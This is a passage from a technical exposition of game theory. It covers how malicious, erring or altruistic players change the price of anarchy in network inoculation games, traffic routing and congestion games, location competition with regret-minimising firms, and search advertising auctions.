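and for any b at least √π/48, so the fear factor is at most 48/√π, or about 27. This is only a ceiling. They obtained it by dividing a lower limit on PoB(b) by an upper limit on the price of anarchy, and both limits leave a lot of room. Schmid describes the price of malice in this case as growing at least linearly in b, but over the range where the first bound applies, its second factor rises only from 1 to about 1.25.

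On the grid with alternating rows, comparing the total costs directly gives a much tighter limit on the fear factor. Without liars, the worst equilibrium costs n. With a few known liars, half the rows are still fully protected in some equilibrium, so the worst equilibrium costs at least about n/2. The fear factor therefore cannot exceed about 2, and with four liars in the example it is at most 1.6. It cannot fall below 1, because an owner who prepares for the worst never faces an expected cost above 1.

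With a constant limit of this kind, fear cannot close most of the gap in a large network. The price of anarchy grows with the cube root of n/L. With ten million computers (n) and a cost of 100 per infection (L), the worst equilibrium costs at least 11 times as much as the optimum. Halving that cost would still leave it at more than 5 times the optimum.

Dabrowski objects that the analysis uses a different equilibrium in each of the two cases, with little explanation of why. Even without liars, the example has an equilibrium in which diagonal lines of protection enclose clusters of 50, with a social cost of about 5,900. A planner who could suggest that equilibrium would do slightly better than the rows do when players fear nine liars, without needing players to fear liars at all. The fear factor compares worst equilibria, so it can show a gain when the best available outcome has not improved.

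### Networks with a hub

A grid limits the damage that any one liar can do, because no computer has more than four neighbours. In a star, by contrast, 9,999 computers are each linked only to a central one. With L still 100, the best outcome is for only the central computer to be protected, which is also an equilibrium and has a total cost of 101. If the central computer's owner is lying, the other 9,999 form a single cluster with it and lose 100 each, for a total of 999,900. The worst equilibrium without malice costs about 10,000, so the price of malice is 100, which equals L and is far higher than even 49 liars produce on the grid.

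Fear of liars is harmful on the star. If owners know that there is one liar, each has to allow for the possibility that the central owner is lying. At most 99 of the outer owners are then willing to go without protection, and every equilibrium in which owners do not randomise costs at least 9,900. The best equilibrium costs about a hundred times as much as before, and the worst is hardly any better. So the favourable result on the grid does not carry over to a network where one trusted computer protects everybody else.

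Later work confirms that the shape of the network strongly affects the game even when no player is malicious. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman, 2023) studies growing networks with a fixed ratio between the costs of protection and infection. The price of anarchy can reach order n on a star, and order √(nΔ) on networks where no computer has more than Δ links. It stays constant on well-connected random networks, because even the best plan there has to protect or sacrifice a large part of the network.

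These results also depend on how the virus spreads. DiCicco and colleagues consider a virus that starts at two computers and infects another only if at least two of its neighbours have it. An outer computer on a star has just one neighbour, so it can have the virus only if the virus starts there. The price of anarchy on the star therefore drops to a constant, and a lying central owner no longer puts anyone else at risk. The price of anarchy is still of order n on some other networks, such as one where two linked central computers are each connected to all the rest.

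*Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) analyses a related game in which a designer first chooses the network's links and the members then decide on their own protection. The paper finds that a suitable design can fully remove the inefficiency of leaving protection to individuals, even when some members are malicious.

### Milder fear, imitation and friendship

Assuming that owners fear the worst case is extreme. Suppose instead that owners on the grid know there are four liars but think each is equally likely to be any of the 5,000 who claim protection in the row equilibrium. A row of 100 unprotected computers has 200 neighbours that claim protection, so its owners expect 0.16 liars among them, which raises their expected cost from 1 to about 1.16. They would accept clusters of nearly 90 computers, compared with 19 if they feared the worst, so knowing about the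 liars changes their behaviour far less under this assumption. Schmid lists such probabilistic models among the open questions, and *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) uses one for traffic.

Owners may also choose without calculating. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) models owners who see only their neighbours' choices and results, tend to copy the more successful neighbours, and occasionally switch at random. In star networks and in networks where every computer is linked to every other, the long-run average cost can be well above that of the worst equilibrium. The limit of 1 per owner no longer applies, because it depends on owners buying protection whenever their risk is too high.

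Concern for others can break up large clusters without any threat. In *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) model owners who give some weight to the costs of their immediate neighbours. In a row of 100, an owner near the middle has a cost of 1 with or without protection, but buying it roughly halves the risk of the owners on either side, so even slight concern for them is enough to make the owner buy it. Meier and colleagues prove that the total cost of the worst equilibrium among such owners is never higher than that of the worst one among purely selfish owners. On a network where everyone is linked to everyone, it can be lower by a factor of at most 4/3. However, the total cost can rise again as the weight on neighbours increases.

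Malicious players improve welfare in some games but not in others. Meier and colleagues report that a follow-up study found no such gain in a simple game where players build a network by choosing their own links, although other researchers have found gains in some traffic games.

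## Traffic that is partly malicious or partly altruistic

In a road network with straight-line latencies, optimising drivers can waste only a limited amount of time through their own selfishness, whatever the erring drivers do. Suppose the erring drivers keep to fixed routes and put traffic y on a road whose latency is a times its traffic plus b. If the optimising drivers add traffic x, the road takes

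a(x + y) + b = ax + (ay + b).

This is still a straight line in x, with a larger constant term. The optimising drivers are therefore in an ordinary routing game, and at equilibrium they spend at most 4/3 of the least total time they could achieve by coordinating. The 4/3 bound holds at any level of demand (*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, 2025), so it applies however many drivers optimise.

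The same factor applies if the erring drivers' time also counts. With latencies fixed at their equilibrium values, no rerouting of the optimising drivers can lower their total time. The erring drivers' routes do not change, so this inequality still holds when their time is added to both sides. The other two steps of the proof for Pigou's price of anarchy then apply to all the traffic.

The strategic loss is therefore at most a third of the conditional optimum, meaning the lowest cost that the optimising drivers could achieve with the erring traffic held fixed. If an equilibrium costs ρ times the unconditional optimum, the conditional optimum must cost at least 3ρ/4 times as much, and the excess over 1 is loss from errors. For example, when a fifth of drivers took a road of latency 100x because it looked quick on the map, the average time was 4.8 times the optimum. The bound implies that perfect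 coordination among the rest could not have brought it below 3.6 times the optimum. (In fact it could not have lowered it at all.)

For steeper latencies, the argument needs a family of functions that is closed under replacing x with x + y. Polynomials with nonnegative coefficients form such a family. The formulas in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* then give a factor of 1.63 for quadratic latencies and 1.90 for cubic ones.

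Latencies proportional to traffic do not form such a family, because the shift adds a constant. On roads with these latencies, selfish drivers reach the optimum when nobody errs, so the price of anarchy is 1. Suppose there are two roads of latency x, and half the drivers always take the first. The others all choose the second, and everybody takes time 1/2. The total travel time is still the lowest possible, but the optimising drivers could cut their own average to 0.4375 if a quarter of them moved to the first road, which would slow the drivers already there. Their own time is thus 8/7 of its conditional optimum.

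The 4/3 bound is also less useful when erring drivers react to other drivers' routes. It still holds at any equilibrium if we treat the erring drivers' equilibrium routes as fixed, but it no longer measures what coordination could achieve, because the erring drivers would change their routes in response.

### Malicious drivers who react

In *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008) let one malicious player control a share β of the traffic and route it to maximise the average delay of the other drivers, who each take a quickest route. At an equilibrium, neither side could do better given what the other is doing.

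Such an equilibrium may not exist unless the malicious player randomises. In their example, one unit of malicious traffic and one unit of selfish traffic share two identical roads, each with latency x². Because the latency curves upwards, the malicious player does more damage by putting all its traffic on one road than by splitting it. The selfish drivers then all move to the other road, and the malicious player wants to follow them.

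If the malicious player instead tosses a coin to choose one route for all its traffic, the selfish drivers split evenly and neither side has a reason to change. A selfish driver then takes 1/4 or 9/4 with equal probability, for an average of 1.25. If the malicious traffic also split evenly, each selfish driver would take 1. With latency x, the malicious player would gain nothing by concentrating its traffic rather than splitting it evenly. Babaioff and colleagues prove that an equilibrium without randomising always exists when latencies are straight lines or flatten out as traffic rises. For any continuous latencies, there is an equilibrium in which only the malicious player randomises.

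*Equilibria for networks with malicious users*, an earlier paper by Karakostas and Viglas, models the malicious traffic as many independent users. They cannot all follow one coin toss, and if each tosses their own coin, the traffic splits evenly. The two models agree when latencies are straight lines, but when latencies curve upwards, one malicious player can do more harm than the independent users can.

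### Roads side by side

When the roads run side by side between the same two points, malicious traffic cannot make the selfish drivers slower than they would be if everyone were selfish. Let L be everyone's travel time in the all-selfish case. If the selfish drivers took longer than L, every road would take longer than L, since otherwise they would switch. Every road in use at the all-selfish equilibrium would then carry more traffic than before, which is impossible because the total traffic is the same. With straight-line latencies, L is at most 4/3 of the optimum, so the selfish drivers' average time is too, for every β.

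Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, ask how much damage malice does when all the other drivers coordinate. On roads of this kind with straight-line latencies, they prove that the coordinated drivers' average time is at most

1 + β/2

times the optimum without malice, and also at most 4/3 times it. The first limit is lower until β reaches 2/3. Since the other drivers coordinate, this is a bound on the loss from errors alone.

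To prove the first limit, let the coordinated drivers send 1 − β times the optimal traffic down each road. The optimal average time is A + B, where A comes from congestion and B from the constant terms.

1. The malicious player does the most harm by sending all its traffic down the road where congestion adds most to the latency. Call that addition, at the optimal traffic, c. The coordinated drivers' average time is then (1 − β)(A + B) + β(c + B).
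2. At the optimum, twice the congestion time plus the constant term is the same on every road in use. The average of this sum over all drivers is 2A + B, so c is at most A + B/2.
3. Hence c + B is at most 3/2 of A + B, and the average time is at most 1 + β/2 times the optimum.

On Pigou's roads, the malicious traffic takes the variable road, and so do half of the coordinated drivers. The average time for all coordinated drivers is (3 + β)/4, or 1 + β/3 times the optimum. With 30% of the traffic malicious, this average rises from 0.75 to 0.825. If the remaining drivers are selfish instead of coordinated, they all take the variable road and their time is 1 for every β. The gap per driver stays at 1/4, of which β/4 is loss from errors and (1 − β)/4 is strategic loss.

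Selfish drivers would also have taken the variable road, so malice does exactly as much harm as selfishness here. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that this holds for all parallel roads with straight-line latencies, because one of the malicious player's best strategies is always to route the traffic as selfish drivers would.

With straight-line latencies, an equilibrium without randomising exists even on general networks, although the paper suggests it might not. This follows from the standard minimax theorem, because the coordinated drivers' cost is convex in their own routing and linear in the malicious player's.

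### Networks with one long route

Malice can do far more damage on other networks. Suppose m routes run side by side, each with one stretch whose latency is proportional to its traffic, and free links allow a single long route to pass through all m stretches. The malicious player takes the long route, while the others divide evenly among the short ones. Each stretch carries (1 − β)/m + β, so the others' delay is

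1 + β(m − 1)

times what it would be without malice. With ten routes, 1% of malicious traffic adds 9% to everyone else's time. With a thousand routes, the same 1% makes their journeys almost eleven times as long.

No bound that depends only on β holds for all these networks. Coordination would not help the other drivers, because they already divide themselves in the best way, so errors cause the whole increase. Chakrabarty and colleagues use such a network to show that the harm can grow in proportion to the number of roads.

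Steeper latencies increase the harm. Babaioff and colleagues define the "price of malice" as the proportional rise in the others' delay per unit of traffic that turns malicious, when only a tiny amount does. Moscibroda and colleagues used the term for a ratio of two worst cases. With latencies xᵈ and m routes, Babaioff's rate in this network is d(m − 1). For d = 4 and ten routes, making 1% of the traffic malicious raises the others' delay by 41%.

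### The windfall of malice

Babaioff and colleagues also found a network in which the rate is negative, meaning that the other drivers gain when some of the traffic turns malicious. They call this the windfall of malice. Their network resembles the one in Braess's paradox:

- A narrow road of latency x/2 runs from the start to town U, and another from town D to the finish.
- Two middle roads, each of latency x, connect U to D. A free link lets a driver use both in succession.
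- A bypass that always takes 1 runs from the start to D, and another from U to the finish.

When no drivers are malicious, everyone drives from the start through U and D to the finish, with half of them on each middle road, and each trip takes 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. The lowest possible average travel time is 7/6, which occurs when only a third of the drivers use the middle roads and the rest are divided between the two bypasses.

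The malicious player does the most harm by covering both narrow roads and both middle roads, whatever the others do. This slows the middle roads and pushes some selfish drivers onto the bypasses, where they use only one narrow road instead of two. For β up to 0.6, each selfish driver takes

1.5 − β/6.

By β = 0.6 they have all left the middle roads. After that, more malicious traffic only slows the narrow roads, and their time rises again to (5 + β)/4. The table splits the gap between their average time and 7/6.

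| Malicious share β | Time of each selfish driver | Loss from errors | Strategic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.45 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 0.28 | 0 |

The malicious traffic always worsens the best achievable outcome. The selfish drivers gain because, up to β = 0.6, that traffic reduces their strategic loss by more than it adds to the loss from errors.

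If the narrow roads have latency xᵈ/2 and the middle roads (2x)ᵈ/2, the price of malice is −d/9. The magnitude of this rate grows without bound as d increases, but the total gain is bounded. A selfish driver's journey always takes at least 1, so malicious traffic can cut their original travel time by at most a third.

### Players who may be malicious

In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, Martin Gairing considers finitely many players, each of whom knows only the probability that any other player is malicious. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* that without malice, the price of anarchy for finitely many players and straight-line latencies is 5/2. This value is higher than the 4/3 for large populations because one player's choice can noticeably change the load on a resource.

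Let Δ be the expected number of malicious players. If everyone has the same probability of being malicious, the selfish players' average delay at any equilibrium is at most

Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2

times the optimum without malice. Gairing also constructs games in which the ratio exceeds Δ + 2. In the limit of many players it approaches Δ + 2 + 1/(Δ + 2), which equals 5/2 when Δ is zero.

| Expected number of malicious players | Worst ratio is at least | Worst ratio is at most |
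|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.14 | 9 |
| 11 | 13.08 | 16 |

As in the virus game, the number of malicious players matters more than their share. The ratio can exceed 3 even if only one player in a million is expected to be malicious, because a malicious player can use every resource at once.

Gairing also gives a windfall example with three players and six resources, g₁, g₂, g₃, h₁, h₂ and h₃. Each resource's latency is the number of players using it. Player 1 can use g₁ and h₁, or g₂, h₂ and h₃, or all six. The other players have the same options with the indices shifted cyclically by one or two places. If everybody takes the two-resource option, each player has a cost of 2. If everybody takes the three-resource option, each has a cost of 5. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to the two-resource option would still have a cost of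 5.

Now suppose each player is malicious with a small probability p, and a malicious player uses all six resources. This raises the expected cost of using three resources more than that of using two, which breaks the tie. The bad equilibrium disappears, and the only one left costs 2 + 4p. The worst case therefore improves by a factor of nearly 5/2, the largest improvement possible with straight-line latencies, because no equilibrium without malice costs more than 5/2 times the optimum.

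This windfall is more fragile than the one on the roads. The good equilibrium existed before malicious players were added, and they make it slightly worse. A tiny charge for each resource used would have broken the tie without them.

With finitely many players, an equilibrium without randomising can fail to exist even when latencies are straight lines. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver is malicious with probability p. In the natural candidate for an equilibrium, the drivers take different roads when selfish, and each takes the other's road when malicious. A selfish driver then meets the other with probability p by staying and 1 − p by switching, so the arrangement is stable only if p is at most 1/2. Gairing proves that when p is above 1/2, the drivers have no equilibrium without randomising. Deciding whether a given game has such an equilibrium is NP-complete,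 even when each player uses a single resource.

### Altruists on parallel roads

An altruistic driver minimises everyone's total time rather than their own. On Pigou's roads, one more driver on the variable road takes time x and also adds x to the others' total, so an altruist treats that road as if it took 2x. Altruists therefore choose the constant road as long as more than half of the traffic is on the variable one. While their share β is below 1/2, they reduce the gap by the same amount as drivers who take the constant road out of habit. But altruists keep the traffic evenly split once β reaches 1/2, so the gap stays at zero for larger β.

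Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, prove a general result for games in which each of finitely many players picks one resource from the same list, such as a machine to run a job on. With straight-line latencies and a share β of complete altruists, the price of anarchy is at most

(4 − 2β)/(3 − β).

It falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists, and to 1 when all are.

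The proof uses the same shift as the derivation for fixed erring traffic. It separates resources used by at least one altruist from those used only by selfish players. Resources with an altruist never carry more traffic than in some optimal outcome, because an altruist would otherwise move. If everyone on those resources is held fixed, the remaining selfish players are in a game with shifted latencies, where the factor of 4/3 applies. That factor therefore affects only the cost on resources without altruists, which is at most 2(1 − β)/(2 − β) of the total cost. With very many players, this share is at most 1 − β, and the bound improves to 4/(3 + β).

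The bound assumes that nobody randomises. If ten players each pick one of ten identical machines at random, the expected total cost is 19, compared with an optimum of 10. Chen and colleagues show that these random choices form an equilibrium however altruistic the players are, because no single player can lower the expected total by choosing a particular machine. With more machines and players, the ratio of expected to optimal cost approaches 2.

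### Altruists who make traffic worse

Altruists can raise the total cost if some drivers cannot use every road. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, compares a mixed population with an entirely selfish one. For series-parallel networks and polynomial latencies of degree d, the largest possible ratio of their total costs is

1 + dβ for β up to 1/2, and 1 + d(1 − β) for larger β.

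The possible harm is therefore greatest when half the drivers are altruists. With straight-line latencies it then reaches 1.5, compared with at most 4/3 from selfishness alone. It exceeds 4/3 whenever altruists make up between a third and two thirds of the traffic.

Brown's examples need only three parallel roads. In a version without ties, a bypass always takes 1.9, the main road takes 2x when a fraction x of drivers use it, and a private road takes 1 but is open to only half the drivers. If everyone is selfish, the half with access take the private road, the other half take the main road, and every journey takes 1.

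Now suppose the drivers without access become altruists. With half the traffic on the main road, one more driver there takes time 1 and adds another 1 to the others' total. Together these exceed the bypass time of 1.9, so the altruists take the bypass. But selfish drivers from the private road replace them until the main road again takes 1. Nobody else is faster, so the average rises to 1.45. As the bypass time approaches 2, the increase approaches Brown's limit of 50%.

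Most of this increase is loss from errors. With the altruists on the bypass, the selfish drivers could lower the average only to 1.325, by splitting evenly between the main and private roads.

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that total travel time never rises as the share of altruists grows if the network is series-parallel, every driver can use every route, and latencies are polynomials with no negative coefficients. This guarantee can fail if a rule closes some combination of roads to everyone, even though altruists and selfish drivers still have the same options. In one of their examples, traffic from one road may not turn onto another, and the total rises from 4 to 5 when half the drivers become altruists.

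With finitely many players, altruism can also stabilise bad outcomes. According to *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008), altruists can affect whether an equilibrium without randomising exists at all, although Chen and colleagues note that one always exists with straight-line latencies. Suppose every player gives weight α to the total cost and 1 − α to their own. Here α is a degree of altruism that all players share, not the proportion of altruists. For players who may use several resources at once, the price of anarchy with straight-line latencies is

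(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

which rises from 5/2 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists.

Chen and colleagues reach this limit with a game much like Gairing's. Each of three players can use either one g and one h resource, or one g and two h resources. With complete altruists, the latency of each g is its number of users, and the latency of each h is twice its number of users. If all players take the smaller option, each has a latency of 3 and the total is 9. If all take the larger one, each has a latency of 9 and the total is 27.

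A player who switches alone to the smaller option lowers their own cost from 9 to 8 but raises the others' combined cost by 1. A selfish player would switch, but a complete altruist has no reason to because the total cost stays at 27. All three players would have to move together to reach the optimum.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for players with different degrees of altruism. The bound depends only on the highest and lowest degrees, and it is 7 for any mixture of selfish players and complete altruists. They do not show that any game reaches it.

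The best equilibrium becomes more efficient as altruism increases. When all players share the same α, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. A planner who can suggest an outcome therefore benefits from altruism even in games where the worst equilibrium gets worse.

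## Competition for locations and advertising slots against unpredictable rivals

A firm choosing where to open a shop may face rivals with no discernible strategy. They might pick the wrong town, close without warning or set out to ruin a competitor. A guarantee for such a market must hold however those rivals choose. This kind of guarantee is possible for roads where latency rises linearly with traffic, because fixed erring traffic only shifts the latencies that the other drivers face. It is also possible in competition for locations, even when the optimising firms are not at an equilibrium. Each of them only has to do about as well over time as it would have done by staying in the best single location.

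### Comparing players' payoffs with their part of the optimum

Many proofs about the price of anarchy follow the same steps, which Roughgarden calls a smoothness argument. Let s be any outcome and s* the best one. Suppose player i alone switches to their part of the optimum, sᵢ*, while everyone else stays put, and write Πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) for the payoff player i would then get. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s,

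Σ Πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s).

When current welfare is far below the optimum, the right-hand side is large, so some players would do well by switching. At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching. Hence

W(s) ≥ Σ Πᵢ(s) ≥ Σ Πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s),

and rearranging shows that W(s) is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the benchmark. The first inequality allows welfare to include gains to people outside the game, such as customers.

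For costs, the condition is Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). Take a congestion game with finitely many players in which each resource's latency equals its number of users. If z players use a resource now and y would use it at the optimum, anyone who switches to it alone finds at most z + 1 users there. The y possible switches therefore cost at most y(z + 1) on that resource, and for whole numbers

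y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Summing this over the resources gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The same values work for every affine latency function with non-negative coefficients, and they give the 5/2 bound for finite congestion games.

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that player i would not gain by switching to one particular action, sᵢ*. The smoothness condition holds at every outcome. The argument therefore still works if play never converges to an equilibrium, provided that each player does as well on average as they would have by always playing sᵢ*.

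### Regret

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, replaced the equilibrium assumption with a weaker one of this kind. Suppose a game repeats for T rounds, and sᵗ is the outcome in round t. A player's regret is the average amount by which the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually did:

maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ Πᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) − (1/T) Σₜ Πᵢ(sᵗ).

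For example, a souvenir seller who moves around a city might earn $100 a day over a season. If the seller would have earned $112 a day by staying at the best single spot, with the other sellers making the same moves, the seller's regret is $12 a day.

Simple methods make regret shrink towards zero. In one, a seller gives each spot a weight, raises the weights of spots that would have done well, and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. With the best methods, regret falls in proportion to 1/√T. This holds for any sequence of moves by the rivals, even if they are trying to cause harm.

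The price of total anarchy is the benchmark divided by the lowest average welfare that players with low regret can produce. Nobody has regret at an equilibrium, so this ratio is never smaller than the price of anarchy. Blum and colleagues prove that the two are equal in several families of games.

Players with low regret need not settle into an equilibrium. Suppose three sellers share two squares with 10 tourists each and a side street with 1 tourist. They rotate daily, so each spends a third of the time in each place and averages 7 customers. A seller who always stayed in one square would share it two days out of three and average 6.7 customers, so no seller has regret. Yet every day, the seller in the side street has 1 customer and could have had 5 by moving to a square.

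A player who always makes the best reply to rivals' latest moves can still have high regret. Blum and colleagues cite an example by Goemans and others in which players who do this earn average payoffs that tend to zero as the number of players grows, although each could have secured a payoff of 1 in every round.

### Firms choosing locations

Let V be the total value that a set of occupied locations creates for firms and customers together. V counts as social welfare here. The guarantee requires four conditions:

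- V is monotone, meaning that adding a location never lowers it.
- V is submodular. If A is part of a larger set D, adding a location x to D raises V by no more than adding x to A would: V(D ∪ x) − V(D) ≤ V(A ∪ x) − V(A).
- Each firm earns at least its marginal contribution, which is the amount by which V would fall if the firm left.
- The firms' payoffs add up to at most V.

A game in which internet providers enter towns and split each town's customers equally meets these conditions if V is the number of households with access. The first provider in a town adds all of the town's households to V, and a second adds nothing. Adrian Vetta introduced this family of games in 2002 and proved that, when V is monotone, welfare at any equilibrium is at least half the benchmark.

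Now suppose some rivals are Byzantine. Let S be the locations of the k optimising firms, E the locations of the erring firms, and Ω = {σ₁, ..., σₖ} the best locations the optimising firms could choose if they had the market to themselves. The proof by Blum and colleagues adds up the comparisons for the optimising firms only. At an equilibrium, it runs as follows.

1. V is monotone, so V(Ω) ≤ V(Ω ∪ S ∪ E).
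2. Start from S ∪ E and add the locations σᵢ one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more than it would if firm i had first given up its present location. Writing S₋ᵢ for the other optimising firms' locations, V(Ω ∪ S ∪ E) ≤ V(S ∪ E) + Σ [V(S₋ᵢ ∪ E ∪ σᵢ) − V(S₋ᵢ ∪ E)].
3. Each bracket is the marginal contribution firm i would make at σᵢ, so the firm would earn at least that much there. At an equilibrium, it earns at least as much where it is. The brackets therefore add up to at most the optimising firms' present payoffs, and these are at most V(S ∪ E), because no erring firm's payoff is negative.
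4. Combining the steps gives V(Ω) ≤ 2V(S ∪ E).

Total value is therefore at least half of what the optimising firms could have achieved alone. The proof makes no assumptions about why the erring firms are where they are or whether they would gain by moving.

If the game repeats, the same steps apply to averages over the rounds, even if the erring firms move in every round. If each optimising firm has regret of at most r, average welfare is at least (V(Ω) − kr)/2. If these firms can only come within a factor c of the best fixed location's payoff, the guarantee weakens from 1/2 to 1/(1 + c).

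When the erring firms stay in fixed locations, the proof also bounds the strategic loss. Ω can be any set of locations open to the optimising firms, including the one that is best given E. Since V(Ω ∪ E) is also at most V(Ω ∪ S ∪ E), the remaining steps show that equilibrium welfare is at least half of the conditional benchmark. The strategic loss is therefore at most half of that benchmark, however badly the erring firms chose.

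Step 1 requires monotonicity. If an erring firm could open a polluting factory that drove customers away from every shop nearby, V would fall and the step would no longer hold. Blum and colleagues note that in some other games, Byzantine players can make welfare arbitrarily bad.

### A guarantee that depends on the share of erring firms

Half of what the optimising firms could achieve alone may be very little if only a few firms optimise. To compare welfare with W*, the most that all n firms could achieve together, suppose that the erring firms are a fraction β of the n firms, chosen at random, and that V is zero when no firm is present.

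Take the locations in the best plan for all n firms and list the firms in any fixed order. Let mᵢ be the value that firm i's location adds to the locations of the firms before it. These amounts add up to W*. Now remove the erring firms from the plan. By submodularity, each remaining firm adds at least mᵢ to the remaining firms before it, so their part of the plan is worth at least the sum of their mᵢ. Each firm has probability 1 − β of being one of them, so the expected value of that sum is (1 − β)W*. The optimising firms could have achieved at least this much alone, and actual welfare is at least half of what they could have achieved. Therefore

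expected welfare ≥ ((1 − β)/2) W*,

and the expected welfare gap is at most ((1 + β)/2) W*. The guarantee is 50% of the benchmark when nobody errs, 40% when a fifth of the firms err and 25% when half do.

The following example comes close to this limit. Five local shops can each open only in their own town. Five chains can each open in any of those towns, or in a suburb that only it can reach. Every town and suburb is worth 100. If two firms open in the same place, competition drives their prices down to cost, so neither earns anything and the customers receive the whole 100.

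The best plan puts the local shops in their towns and the chains in their suburbs, for a total of 1,000. But there is also an equilibrium in which the chains occupy the five towns and the total is 500. Each chain earns 100 and would earn no more in its suburb, and the local shops would earn nothing by opening.

Now suppose two of the ten firms, chosen at random, close for no reason. The table shows the lowest total value at any equilibrium among the other eight firms.

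| Firms that close | Probability | Local shops left | Chains left | Lowest total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two local shops | 2/9 | 3 | 5 | 500 |
| Two chains | 2/9 | 5 | 3 | 500 |
| One of each | 5/9 | 4 | 4 | 400 |

The expected total is 444, compared with a guarantee of 400. No other behavior by the two erring firms could do more damage. Every remaining chain can still earn 100 in its own suburb, and every remaining local shop will serve its town if nobody else does.

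The eight remaining firms could achieve 800 by cooperating, so the loss from errors is 200 and the average strategic loss is 356. Without errors, the whole gap of 500 was strategic loss. The closures reduce the achievable welfare by 200 but widen the gap by only 56 on average, because half of the firms added nothing at the bad equilibrium.

With many more firms in the same proportions, nearly equal numbers of local shops and chains remain. The chains can then keep almost all of the local shops out of their towns, and expected welfare falls to (1 − β)/2 of the benchmark. No better guarantee that uses only β is possible for this family of games.

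The guarantee averages over which firm errs. Suppose one firm among ten controls a site worth 910, and the other nine control sites worth 10 each. If the large firm errs, the guarantee is only 45 out of 1,000. The expected value is still at least 450, because the large firm errs only one time in ten. But if large firms are more likely to err than small ones, this averaged guarantee no longer holds, and a bound has to account for how much of the best plan's value depends on the erring firms.

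### Advertising slots on a search page

When someone searches the web, the search engine sells the advertising slots beside the results in an automated auction. *Improved Social Welfare Bounds for GSP at Equilibrium* (Lucier and Paes Leme, 2010) studies the generalised second-price auction, then the most common type. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the slot that attracts the most clicks, the next-highest gets the second slot, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below.

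Let αₖ be the number of clicks in slot k, and vᵢ the value of a click to advertiser i. Social welfare is the sum over all slots of αₖvᵢ, where i is the advertiser in slot k. It includes the search engine's revenue, so payments cancel out. Welfare is highest when the advertisers with the highest values per click get the slots with the most clicks.

The auction does not always produce that order. Suppose the top slot gets 100 clicks and the second gets 50. Advertiser A values a click at $2 and B values one at $1. If B bids $1 and A bids nothing, B wins the top slot for free. A gets 50 free clicks, worth $100. To take the top slot, A would have to pay $1 for each of 100 clicks, which would also leave $100 in profit. So neither gains by changing their bid. Welfare is $200, but it would be $250 if A had the top slot and B the second.

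*Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) proves that this ratio of 1.25 is the worst possible with two slots when advertisers know each other's values and do not randomise. With any number of slots, the ratio is at most 1.282. But advertisers change from one search to the next, and some bid without understanding the auction.

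### Bidders who do not understand the auction

No auction can guarantee a share of the full benchmark when some bidders are irrational, because the bidder who values clicks most might bid zero. Lucier and Paes Leme therefore compare total welfare with the best that the rational bidders could achieve by themselves. They prove that this optimum is at most

2/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 3.16

times the expected welfare of the auction. The bound holds for any number of slots and bidders, and the rational bidders need not know each other's exact values. The irrational bidders may do anything except bid more than a click is worth to them.

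Caragiannis and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound of 4 with a simple argument that also shows where that exception matters. Let k be the slot that rational bidder i would get in the best arrangement of the rational bidders alone, and suppose i bids half their value, vᵢ/2.

- If this wins slot k or a better one, i pays at most vᵢ/2 per click and makes a profit of at least αₖvᵢ/2.
- Otherwise, whoever holds slot k must have bid at least vᵢ/2. Nobody bids above their value, so a click is worth at least vᵢ/2 to that advertiser.

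In both cases, i's profit is at least αₖvᵢ/2 minus the value that slot k creates for its present holder. At an equilibrium, i earns at least this much. Summing this bound over the rational bidders shows that their total profit is at least half of their own optimum, minus the auction's welfare. Their total profit is also at most the auction's welfare, so the auction's welfare is at least a quarter of their optimum.

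A random bid improves the bound to 3.16. Bidder i draws a bid y between 0 and (1 − 1/e)vᵢ, with probability density 1/(vᵢ − y). Lower bids leave more profit per click but win less often, and this density balances the two. If b is the bid that i must beat to win slot k, the expected profit is at least αₖ((1 − 1/e)vᵢ − b). This replaces the factor 1/2 in the simple argument with 1 − 1/e, about 0.63.

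Caragiannis and colleagues lowered the bound further, to 2.927, and extended it to cover irrational bidders who do not overbid. The bound also holds when advertisers' values are correlated, which is likely when they all depend on what the person is searching for. If nobody is irrational but bidders reach only a fraction 1 − ε of their best possible profit, the bound becomes 1.2553 + 1.6722/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 3.11, so small misjudgements weaken the guarantee only slightly.

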